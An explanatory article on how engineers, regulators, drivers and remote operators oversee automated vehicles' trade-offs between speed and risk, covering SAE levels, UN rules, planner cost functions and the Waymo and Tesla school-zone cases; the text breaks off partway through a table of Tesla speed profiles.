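# How people oversee automated vehicle decisions that trade speed against risk

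## Speed, risk and the people who oversee the vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Many of the software's choices trade time against risk. Driving faster, leaving a smaller gap, overtaking sooner or taking a shorter route usually saves time but makes a crash more likely or more violent. People can influence these choices at several points. Engineers and regulators set limits beforehand, drivers watch the road and brake, passengers ask the vehicle to stop, and staff in distant control rooms help vehicles that have got stuck. These people differ greatly in what they can do and how much time they have to do it.

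Suppose something blocks the lane ahead of two cars, one travelling at 50 km/h and the other at 60 km/h. Both take 1 second to react and then brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A car with speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$ stops in a distance

$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$

In metres per second the two speeds are 13.89 and 16.67, which gives:

- at 50 km/h, 13.89 + 13.89²/14 = 27.7 m, or about 28 m
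- at 60 km/h, 16.67 + 16.67²/14 = 36.5 m

If the obstacle stands 27.7 m away, the slower car just stops short of it. The faster car covers 16.7 m before its brakes bite and has 11.0 m left for braking, so it arrives at √(16.67² − 2 × 7 × 11.0) ≈ 11.1 m/s, which is 40 km/h. Over a 10 km trip it would have taken 10 minutes instead of 12. (Two minutes is the most it could save, since the sum assumes no traffic lights and no queues.)

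Quicker reactions do not remove the added risk of driving faster, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If both cars reacted instantly, the slower one would stop in about 14 m, and the faster one would still pass that point at 33 km/h. Going from 60 to 70 km/h is also a worse trade-off than the previous 10 km/h increase, since it saves under a minute and a half over the same 10 km and adds another 10 m to the stopping distance.

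### Where the trade-off turns up

By the same arithmetic, a vehicle's safe speed depends on how far ahead it can sense. A car that needs more distance to stop than its sensors cover can detect an obstacle too late to avoid hitting it. On the assumptions above, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 129 m. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads, therefore requires manufacturers to base a system's declared top speed on its forward detection range, up to a maximum of 130 km/h. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop because it cannot continue and nobody has taken over.

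The car in front also needs room to stop, so if both cars brake equally hard, the gap between them has to cover only the distance the follower travels while reacting, which is 13.9 m at 50 km/h. The regulation sets a passenger car's minimum gap as its speed multiplied by a time that rises with speed, from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 50 km/h the minimum is 20.8 m, which leaves about 7 m to spare if the leader has better brakes. A car that follows half a second closer arrives only half a second sooner. Closer following saves more time indirectly, because other drivers are more likely to cut into wide gaps, and each one pushes the follower back.

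Under the UN rules, a system changing lanes should aim not to make a car approaching from behind slow down, particularly when the system is only passing a slower vehicle. Where traffic leaves no alternative, the approaching car must not have to brake harder than 3.0 m/s². During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the limit rises to 3.7 m/s². The drafters accepted more disturbance to other traffic to get a failing car out of the way than to make a trip quicker. When the sensors detect no car behind, the system must assume there is one at the edge of their range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

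At a junction, an automated car can shorten its wait by accepting a smaller gap in traffic. Crossing traffic at 50 km/h covers 14 m every second, so if the car accepts a gap one second shorter, the next vehicle is 14 m closer as it pulls out. A car that waits for a long gap may be there for minutes on a busy road, which delays its passengers and may tempt drivers behind to take risks.

Route choice comes before all of these decisions. The quickest way across a city may include a difficult turn across traffic or a street full of parked cars, and careful driving can reduce the risk there but not remove it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the familiar "levels" of automation, classes route planning as strategic, and choosing a speed and deciding whether to overtake as tactical. This matters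 for oversight because an automated driving system takes over the tactical decisions, while people normally keep the strategic ones. A passenger may therefore choose the destination but have no say in how fast the vehicle gets there. In a robotaxi fleet, software may also plan the route, for purposes the fleet operator has set.

### Who oversees, and with what powers

The SAE standard has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on every road that a typical driver could manage). Three of them matter most here. In supervised driving (Level 2) the system steers and sets the speed, and a driver must watch the road throughout and is responsible. In conditional automation (Level 3) the system drives within set conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when asked. In driverless operation (Level 4) the system again drives within set conditions, but it needs nobody in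 the vehicle as a fallback. Combined with the distances worked out above, the standard's account of each role gives this division of powers:

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can change | How much time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a supervised car (Level 2) | The road itself and the car's displays | Everything: brake, steer, change the set speed, switch the system off | No warning promised. At 50 km/h, an obstacle 28 m ahead leaves 1 second to start braking |
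| Person on call in a Level 3 car | Possibly a book or a film, until a request or an obvious fault | Can take over at any moment, and must when asked | At least several seconds after a request |
| Robotaxi passenger (Level 4) | The road through the windows and any cabin screen | The destination and, in some designs, a request to stop | No deadline, since safety does not depend on them; the vehicle may delay the stop |
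| Test driver in a prototype | The road, with training on the system's limits | Everything a driver can | No warning promised |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and the vehicle's description of its problem | Can answer a question, or suggest a path or a new goal | Often as long as the vehicle can wait |
| Remote driver | Camera images, which arrive slightly late | Steering, accelerator and brake | As little as a driver on board, less the delay on the link |

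Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes a person's duties more than their controls, since they can brake at any time at either level. A Level 2 driver must constantly judge whether the speed suits the road. UN Regulation No. 171, which sets minimum requirements for driver control assistance systems, accordingly leaves responsibility with the driver. A Level 3 user has no such duty. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (updated May 2026) describes a system that "performs the driving task instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads. A Level 3 user can still correct the system's trade-off between speed and risk, but usually has little opportunity to do so, because someone absorbed in a film is in no position to notice that 120 km/h is too fast for heavy spray.

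When the system asks the driver for help, the UN rules for lane-keeping systems require the car to suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays. If the driver still fails to respond, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE's definition of Level 3 is looser. It allows systems that can stop themselves safely in some circumstances, such as where the road has a clear shoulder, and rely on the person in others.

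At Level 4, a person may not always be able to take over. Some driverless vehicles have no controls for a human driver, and a passenger may have only an emergency stop lever. Others let a person drive but may delay the handover. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle in a fast convoy with small gaps, which may keep control until it has left the convoy because a human driver may be unable to hold such gaps safely. Designers may also rule out human takeover if they think it would cause more crashes than it prevents. That reasoning is sound when the person has only just looked up, though it may alarm a driver who has always been able to brake at will.

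A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 with a test driver on board, because SAE's levels describe what the manufacturer intends the finished feature to do. The test driver still watches the road as closely as any Level 2 driver should. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers the training of these drivers. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, recommends training on the driving system, the conditions it can handle and control of the vehicle itself. Ordinary buyers of cars that need supervision do a similar job, usually without such training.

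Remote operators do two different jobs. In remote assistance, a distant person answers questions or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control of its driving. For example, if a driverless car stops in front of a large object in its lane, the assistant might look through the cameras, recognise an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers, accelerates and brakes. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) uses a passing manoeuvre to illustrate the difference. The vehicle counts as Level 3 if the remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, because it depends on a human fallback, but as Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle does the passing itself. Remote driving also involves much more time pressure. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 3 m during a 0.2-second delay on the video link, whereas a remote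 assistant who takes ten seconds to help a stationary car only delays its passengers by that long.

A system's SAE level specifies who should be overseeing it, but not whether anyone is. By SAE's definitions, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person expected to take over when the system requests it, and a Level 2 driver who ignores the road is still the driver.

### Supervising, stepping in and trusting

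Human-factors researchers call this kind of work supervisory control. The automation runs a process by itself, and a person monitors and adjusts it from time to time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, associate it with "traded" control, in which person and machine take turns. Under "shared" control, both act at once. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is an example of traded control because the system controls the speed until the driver takes over. An accelerator pedal that applies forces to guide the driver is an example of shared control. Most oversight of automated driving is traded, so the handover between person and machine matters a great deal. Supervised driving differs from the textbook description of supervisory control in one respect, because the driver has to keep watching rather than check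 from time to time.

An override is a human action that replaces or changes what the automated system was doing, such as braking or turning down the set speed. The lane-keeping regulation defines it more narrowly, as a driver's input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active.

People can make two kinds of mistake when deciding whether to override an automated vehicle. A missed intervention happens when the person leaves the system alone and stepping in would have been better, as when a driver lets the car hold 60 km/h past a school at closing time. An unnecessary intervention happens when the person steps in and the system would have done as well or better, as when a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian the car was already slowing for, and surprises the driver behind. On a real road, it is hard to tell whether an override was necessary,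 because that depends on what the vehicle would have done next, and the override prevents anyone from finding out.

Trust has much to do with which way people err. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and what it can do in the situation at hand. People can miss that match through overtrust or undertrust. Herrmann (2026) writes in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that overtrust endangers lives and equipment, while undertrust produces needless checking and makes person and machine perform worse together. The situation matters because the same driver may trust the same car about right on a dry motorway and far too much in fog, however that trust developed.

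### Policy, approval and override

Oversight also differs in when the person acts. Someone can set a policy in advance, approve a single decision before the vehicle carries it out, or override an action already under way.

A policy sets the trade-off between speed and risk before a situation arises. A driver sets one by choosing a gentler driving mode, and a fleet operator sets one by keeping its vehicles off a dangerous road. The vehicle's planner, the software that scores possible speeds and paths, then applies the policy on every trip. The main advantage is that nobody has to react in time. However, whoever sets the policy cannot foresee the conditions on every street, and a cautious setting makes trips longer even when the caution is unnecessary.

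Regulators also set policies, such as the UN table of following distances. In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by the FIA, an international motoring federation, its advocacy director Stefano Ammirati welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework. For a robotaxi passenger, policies made by regulators and the operator determine nearly all the speed and braking choices that a driver used to make.

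With approval, a person must accept the vehicle's proposal before the vehicle acts on it. The remote assistant who clears a car to drive over an empty bag is approving a decision, as is a driver who confirms a suggested lane change. Approval works when the vehicle can wait. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 m while a person thinks for 3 seconds, which is more than the stopping distance in the opening example. Approval therefore suits a blocked lane or a change of route but is useless for emergency braking.

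An override needs no proposal and can deal with situations nobody foresaw. It is also the most demanding form of oversight, because the person must notice the problem, judge that the vehicle will not handle it, and act, all in the time the traffic allows.

The line between overriding a vehicle's decision and setting its policy is not always clear in practice. In Herrmann's example of a car parking itself, the driver can pause it while a group of small children passes, or briefly take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree. She can also tell it to change direction further from the tree this one time, which adjusts a rule for a single occasion and so falls between an override and a policy. Changing the rules for a future period is closer to setting a policy. Herrmann argues that interventions should remain exceptions, and that a system that routinely needs them should be reconfigured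 or replaced. By that standard, a driver who brakes before the same bend every morning has found a fault in the car's speed policy and would do better to lower the speed setting for that road.

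## How the vehicle chooses a speed and a route

A driver who lowers the speed setting before a bend changes one input to a calculation that the car's planner repeats several times a second. Companies publish little about their planners, and the details differ, but a conventional one works in four steps:

1. It generates candidate paths. Each is a line along the road with a speed at every point, covering the next few seconds. Behind a stopped van, one candidate might wait, another might pass at 20 km/h and another at 40 km/h.
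2. It predicts how everyone nearby will move, usually as several possibilities with a probability for each. A pedestrian at the kerb might get a 97% chance of waiting and a 3% chance of stepping out.
3. It scores every candidate against those predictions.
4. It selects the candidate with the lowest cost, carries out the first moment of it, and starts again with fresh sensor data.

Because the planner repeatedly makes a new plan, the car can begin to pass the van and then drop back. But prediction errors still affect the score. If the planner estimates a 0.1% chance that a child will step out when the true chance is 5%, the car will drive too fast even if the score weights safety heavily. Someone who wants a more careful car may therefore need to correct its predictions rather than its priorities.

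### Scoring the candidates

The formula that produces the score is the objective function. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

$J = w_T T + w_R R + w_C C + w_L L$

Here $T$ is travel time, $R$ is risk, $C$ is discomfort from hard braking and sharp turns, and $L$ is rule-breaking, such as the seconds a car spends across a solid line. Risk is usually the sum, over all possible collisions, of each collision's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The weights set how much the planner trades one term for another. If a second of travel time has a weight of 1, then $w_R$ is the number of seconds the planner will add to the trip to avoid one unit of risk.

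The example of the stopped van shows how much the vehicle's choice depends on that number. The figures below are invented, the weights on time and discomfort are both 1, and no candidate breaks a rule.

| Candidate | Delay (s) | Risk | Discomfort | Cost if $w_R$ = 0.5 | Cost if $w_R$ = 2 | Cost if $w_R$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 20.05 | 20.2 | 22 |
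| Pass at 20 km/h | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 8 | 26 |
| Pass at 40 km/h | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 64 |

With a low weight on risk the car passes fast, with a moderate one it passes slowly, and with a high one it waits. Suppose $w_R$ is 2 and the weight on time triples because the passenger is late. The weighted total is then 9 + 1 + 6 = 16 for the fast pass and 18 + 2 = 20 for the slow one. The car picks the lower total and goes back to passing at 40 km/h, because in a weighted sum a large enough weight on time can always outweigh the added risk.

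A hard cap prevents that. The planner throws out every candidate whose risk exceeds a fixed limit and compares only the rest:

minimise $w_T T + w_C C + w_L L$ subject to $R \le R_{\max}$

If the cap is 2, the fast pass is ruled out however late the passenger is. But a planner that uses only a cap does not count risk below it, so it will take a risk of 1.9 to save a tenth of a second. If every candidate exceeds the cap, the car needs a fallback, such as choosing the least risky option. A cap on each manoeuvre also does not limit the total risk of a trip, because twenty manoeuvres just under the cap add up to a good deal of risk. A sensible design keeps the weight on risk and adds the cap as a backstop. Designers face the same choice over traffic law, since a finite $w_L$ lets the car break a rule when the gain is large enough, while a cap of zero forbids it.

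### How far a weight on risk moves the speed

Doubling the weight on risk sounds like a drastic change. To see what it does, take a trip of length $D$ at a constant speed $v$, with a cost for time and a cost for risk that grows with the fourth power of speed:

$C(v) = \frac{aD}{v} + b v^4$

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

$-\frac{aD}{v^2} + 4bv^3 = 0$, which gives $v^* = \left(\frac{aD}{4b}\right)^{1/5}$

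The best speed is therefore proportional to $b^{-1/5}$. Doubling $b$ lowers it by about 13%, since $2^{-1/5} \approx 0.87$. A car that would have chosen 60 km/h now chooses 52 km/h, and a 10 km trip takes 11.5 minutes instead of 10. The speed changes little because risk rises steeply with speed, so a small reduction in speed removes much of the risk. In this case, $v^4$ falls by 43%. To halve the speed, an engineer would have to multiply $b$ by 32.

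(The formula has an oddity. If $b$ stays fixed, the best speed rises with $D$, so the car drives faster on longer trips. That makes no sense when every extra kilometre brings extra risk. Making the risk term $bDv^4$ fixes it, because $D$ then cancels out, and the 13% stays the same.)

The fourth power comes from research on speed limits. Göran Nilsson, a Swedish traffic researcher, set it out most fully in his Lund University thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model to Describe the Effect of Speed on Safety* (2004), drawing on what happened to crashes in Sweden when speed limits changed. If the mean speed of traffic on a road goes from $v_0$ to $v_1$, the number of fatal crashes changes by the ratio

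$\frac{F_1}{F_0} = \left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^4$

In Nilsson's model, the number of fatal crashes rises with the fourth power of mean speed, so a 10% rise in mean speed brings 46% more fatal crashes. The exponent is 3 for fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and 2 for all crashes with injuries.

Later work supports the general pattern but not a universal exponent of 4. In 2009, Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics re-estimated the model from a much larger set of studies. For fatal crashes, he got an exponent of about 4.1 on rural roads and motorways and 2.6 on urban and residential streets, though the urban figure has a very wide margin of error. With an exponent of 2.6, doubling the weight on risk lowers the best speed by about 18%. In 2013, Elvik reported that an exponential curve fitted the data better than a power curve, so the same percentage change in speed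 matters more on fast roads than on slow ones.

A larger problem for a planner's designer is that Nilsson's model uses the mean speed of all traffic on a road, so it does not give the risk to one car driving faster than the cars around it. Nearly all the data also come from human drivers, whose reaction times may differ from an automated vehicle's. The fourth power is reasonable for a worked example, but a company that used it in a robotaxi would need to check it against that robotaxi's own crashes and near misses.

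### Safe distances and blocked views

Some engineers would rather not estimate probabilities at all. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of fixed rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its best-known rule gives the minimum gap to the car in front:

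$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{acc})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a_{acc}$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

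Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time, then brakes gently at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes hard at 7 m/s², the RSS gap is 13.9 + 1.0 + 31.6 − 13.8 = 32.7 m. This is well above the 20.8 m minimum in the UN lane-keeping rules. The gap shrinks to about 22 m if the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², or to about 21 m if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² but responds in half a second. RSS still trades speed against risk, but it makes the trade-off easier to inspect because the gap depends on four or five physical assumptions that a regulator can read and dispute.

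The 2017 paper on RSS argues that a car following its rules will not cause a crash for which it is to blame, though others may still run into it. This claim depends heavily on how blame is defined, especially when someone appears from a place the car could not see.

For such places RSS has a rule requiring caution where visibility is limited, and the arithmetic is that of stopping distance. If a hidden person could appear at a distance $s$ ahead, a car with response time $t$ and braking $a$ can stop in time only if its speed is at most

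$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2as}$

With a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car can stop for a person it first sees 10 m away if it is travelling at no more than 32 km/h. The limit falls to 20 km/h at 5 m and 10 km/h at 2 m. People can step out from between parked cars at very short range, so a car that was always able to stop for anyone would have to drive very slowly down most city streets.

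Planners therefore need to estimate how likely a hidden person is, which depends on context. In the risk formula above, if the chance of a child running out is ten times higher than usual, $b$ is ten times higher and the best speed falls by 37%, from 40 km/h to 25 km/h. If the chance is a hundred times higher, the best speed falls to 16 km/h. A car can adjust its speed this way only if its software accounts for things like a school, the time of day and a row of cars with their doors opening.

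### Choosing the route

Route planning applies the same objective function to a map. The software breaks the road network into short segments, scores each by adding its time and risk, and searches for the route with the lowest total. Suppose one route takes 12 minutes and carries 6 units of risk, while another takes 15 minutes and carries 3. If the function counts a unit of risk as worse than one minute of delay, the planner takes the slower route; otherwise it takes the quicker one. The planner can also apply a cap, such as finding the quickest route with no more than 4 units of risk. That search needs more computation because the software has to track time and risk separately for many partial routes. Closing particular roads to a fleet is a cruder cap but much easier to check.

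Estimating the risk on each street is harder than searching for a route. Fatal crashes are rare enough that most streets have none in a given year, and a street with no crashes may be safe or may just have little traffic. Analysts therefore have to divide crashes by traffic volume and use data from similar streets. Crash records also describe human drivers. An automated car may have no trouble at a junction where people misjudge the speed of oncoming cars, but may have difficulty with roadworks that people pass easily.

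Route choice can also shift risk from one group to another. If a fleet avoids a dangerous main road by using residential streets, it may make its passengers safer but not the people who live there. The chosen route depends on whose risk is included in $R$, and someone has to make that policy choice before the software can search for a route.

### When a neural network does the planning

With the planners described so far, an overseer could, at least in principle, open the software and read the weight on risk. Many recent systems replace some or all of the planner with a neural network that has learned to drive from examples. The network takes in sensor data and puts out a path. It contains millions of numbers or more, also called weights, but none of them specifies how much a second of travel time or a collision counts.

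In imitation learning, the network copies recorded human driving, so its balance between speed and risk comes from the drivers in the recordings. If they tended to go a little over the limit past schools, the network may do so too, even though nobody decided that it should. In reinforcement learning, the network practises in simulation and is scored with a weighted formula that engineers write. They can inspect the formula, but the trained network may follow it only roughly, especially in situations that were rare during training.

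Engineers can try to infer the weights from the car's driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many different objectives fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. A car that slows near a school might be giving weight to children, to the speed limit or to the brake lights ahead. Testers can separate these possibilities by rerunning the scene in simulation without the children, then without the sign, and so on, but the results cover only the scenes they thought to test. Engineers can also put a readable check around the network, such as a rule that rejects any path that breaks the RSS distance. The overseer can then inspect that outer limit, though the network's choices within it remain opaque.

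### A late passenger, a cyclist and a double yellow line

Even when people can read a vehicle's objective function in full, they still have to decide what should go into it. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put that question to 18 specialists in automated driving, twelve from academia and six from industry, whose fields ranged from motion planning to law and ethics. The Delft team chose to study everyday conflicts rather than the philosophers' dilemma of whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. Everyday conflicts have lower stakes, but they come up all the time, and software has to settle them in advance for every vehicle that runs it.

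In the team's main scenario, a passenger is riding to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its current speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, but the car detects no safe place to pass.

In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 40 km/h comes up behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h. Following the cyclist for 500 m would delay the passenger by 45 seconds. To pass, the car has to gain about 25 m on the cyclist, which takes 4.5 seconds and 50 m of road. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 62 m in that time, so the car needs at least 112 m of clear road in view before pulling out, plus a margin. If a bend limits the view to 80 m, the car cannot safely pass, even if the visible part of the lane is empty.

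The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons a car should consider. The team sorted them into four levels: normative reasons such as fairness and avoiding harm, strategic ones such as arriving on time, tactical ones about dealing with other road users, and operational ones about braking and steering. The experts consistently put safety first when discussing the cyclist. They were more flexible about the law, accepting that circumstances can affect whether a car should follow a rule, and they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. Suryana and colleagues used this to build a framework that prioritizes safety and lets the car depart from a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would defeat the values that matter.

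In the terms used above, that is close to a cap on risk with a finite penalty for rule-breaking. The passenger's lateness counts for something, but it cannot justify endangering the cyclist. A double line is there mainly to prevent head-on collisions, so the case for crossing it is strongest where the car can see well past the end of the manoeuvre. In this scenario it cannot, so waiting seems to me the better of the two options.

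The interviews are more useful as a list of reasons than as a measure of what people would accept. The team recruited its experts through its own contacts and their referrals, and about half of the 35 people it approached agreed to take part. It did not interview ordinary passengers or cyclists.

The study is based on the theory of meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the theory its standard form in 2018, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. The tracing condition requires responsibility for what happens to be traceable to at least one person. Neither condition requires a person to be steering. A car could satisfy tracking while its passenger slept if it slowed for the cyclist as a considerate person would, and it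 could fail tracking even with an alert driver.

Suryana's dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), argues that human reasons do not behave like "isolated cost terms". Being late may justify driving faster on an empty road but count for almost nothing beside a cyclist, and a single fixed weight $w_T$ cannot express that. The weights can change with the situation, but somebody then has to specify how, and the theory of meaningful human control is meant to guide that work. Suryana's design leaves the existing planner in place and adds a supervisory layer that evaluates paths against the reasons of the people affected. His simulator experiments suggest that recorded driving behaviour can reveal aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing on its own.

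### Seventeen miles an hour near a school

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old pupil in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital by ambulance.

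The car was within the 25 mph (40 km/h) speed limit, although a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 ft (12 m) before the crash site. The day was clear and the road was dry.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company's car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo claims, based on its own peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that outsiders could hardly verify this, because Waymo had released no video.

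If Waymo's figures are right, and the modelled human also starts at 17 mph and both brake at 7 m/s², the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. The comparison is therefore between reaction times at the same approach speed.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated-vehicle safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model tests what a driver does once the child is visible, but leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. A careful driver expects children to run out at school drop-off. He points out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

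Waymo's own numbers allow a rough check of his argument. When cars brake equally hard over the same distance, the square of their speed falls by the same amount. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, because 15² is only 225. The highest starting speed that would have avoided the collision is just under 16 mph. Assuming a 1-second reaction time, the modelled human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph, but would have stopped in time after approaching at 13 mph.

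These sums keep the child on the same path and assume that she appears at the same distance from the car, which no real replay would guarantee. They also come after the event. A fair test of the speed has to use what the car could have detected beforehand, and there was plenty of it. The opening document from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". (NHTSA has the child coming from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue. Either would have blocked the view.)

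Going faster also had little benefit. The car had no passenger to delay, and driving 100 m at 17 mph instead of 10 mph saves about 9 seconds. Under the fourth-power formula, a planner that would choose 25 mph on this street at a quiet hour should slow to about 16 mph when the risk is ten times higher, and a tenfold increase seems reasonable beside a school at drop-off. So 17 mph was probably somewhat too fast, even though it was lawful and even if Waymo is right about human reactions. A lower speed would not have guaranteed safety, since a child can always appear closer to the car.

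It is unclear why the Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph. The planner may have kept it well under the limit as a precaution, or the car may have still been accelerating after its turn. The planner's logs should show which, and the reason matters more than the impact speed for judging how the car would behave near another school. Koopman also suggests that Waymo should arguably have avoided school drop-offs. Such a routing cap would have meant dropping the passenger off a few streets away.

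Investigators had published no conclusion by the autumn. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, carried in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome. The report is mainly about a different fault, in which Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. Waymo had recalled the software in December 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after the company reported the fix complete. The agency opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. As in this case, regulators often have to judge a planner by counting incidents after its software has been changed.

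### The school-zone petition against Tesla

The Santa Monica car kept to the speed limit, though the limit may have been too high for that place. A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) received the petition on 23 September and opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant it. The file covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis, an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and lists four reports, three of them social media videos that came with the petition. It records no crashes or injuries.

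Lambert (2026) explains in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that this is not yet a defect investigation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, so the deadline is around 21 January 2027. If the agency grants it, a formal investigation follows and could end in a recall. Lambert also doubts that all 1,000 vehicles are in service and suggests the estimate may come from Texas registration records.

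Three videos are too few to show how often the cars speed, and even a clear video of a car doing 30 mph past a flashing 20 mph sign would not show why. The map might lack the school zone, the cameras might have failed to detect the sign, or the software might have the wrong hours for the lower limit. Better maps or sensing could correct these errors. Alternatively, the planner might have had the correct limit and exceeded it, because its penalty for breaking rules was too low or because a network was trained on drivers who speed. In that case, someone chose the trade-off between time and risk or allowed the car to learn it. To identify such a trade-off, NHTSA would need Tesla's records of what the software detected and which speeds it considered.

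## How people set the trade-off before and during a trip

A person in an automated car can change its balance between speed and risk without driving it. They can cap the speed, pick a named profile such as "Chill", set the planner's weights on time and risk, or let the software infer those weights from past behaviour. Carmakers sell cars with caps and profiles, while user-set weights and learned preferences are found mostly in research.

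| Method | What the person controls | What stays hidden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical cap | The top speed, as a fixed number or relative to the limit | Following gaps, overtaking, and the speed the car picks below the cap | It may be too high for fog or a crowded street. A relative cap is wrong whenever the car has the wrong limit |
| Named profile | A general style, from slow to fast | The actual speeds, and which behaviours change together | An update can change what the name means, and no profile may fit |
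| Direct weights | How much delay the car accepts to avoid a unit of risk | The car's estimates of the risk itself | People struggle to predict what a number will do |
| Learned preferences | Nothing directly, since the software draws on how they drive or react | What the software has inferred, and from which trips | It copies bad habits, or takes inattention for approval |

Suppose a driver on a motorway runs into fog and wants the car to slow from 110 km/h to 80. A speed cap does this at once, though the car may still follow the lorry ahead as closely as before. Moving down one profile might produce 105 or 90, and the driver finds out by watching the speedometer. Doubling the planner's weight on risk would slow the car to about 96 km/h under the fourth-power formula, and the car would also drive slower on clear roads until someone changed the weight back. Software that learns preferences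 might need several foggy drives before it slowed down unprompted.

A cap is the easiest of the four to check, because the driver only has to compare two numbers. A fixed cap of 100 km/h is no use in town, so many systems use an offset, an amount above or below the posted limit. An offset of 10% allows 3 km/h extra on a 30 km/h street and 12 km/h extra on a 120 km/h motorway. An offset also depends on the car having the correct limit. If the software uses a limit of 50 km/h on a 30 km/h street, an offset of zero lets the car drive at 50.

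### Tesla's five speed profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver is responsible for the car's speed. Before version 14, the driver used a scroll wheel on the steering wheel to set how far above or below the speed limit the car would go. The same scroll wheel now selects one of five speed profiles. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, defines each profile in one sentence but gives no speeds. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a road test of version 14.1.4 by the technology columnist and Model 3 owner Larry Magid, gives some idea of the speeds for every profile except the fastest, which he didn't try.

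| Profile | Definition in the manual | What Magid found |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit | Stayed within the limit |
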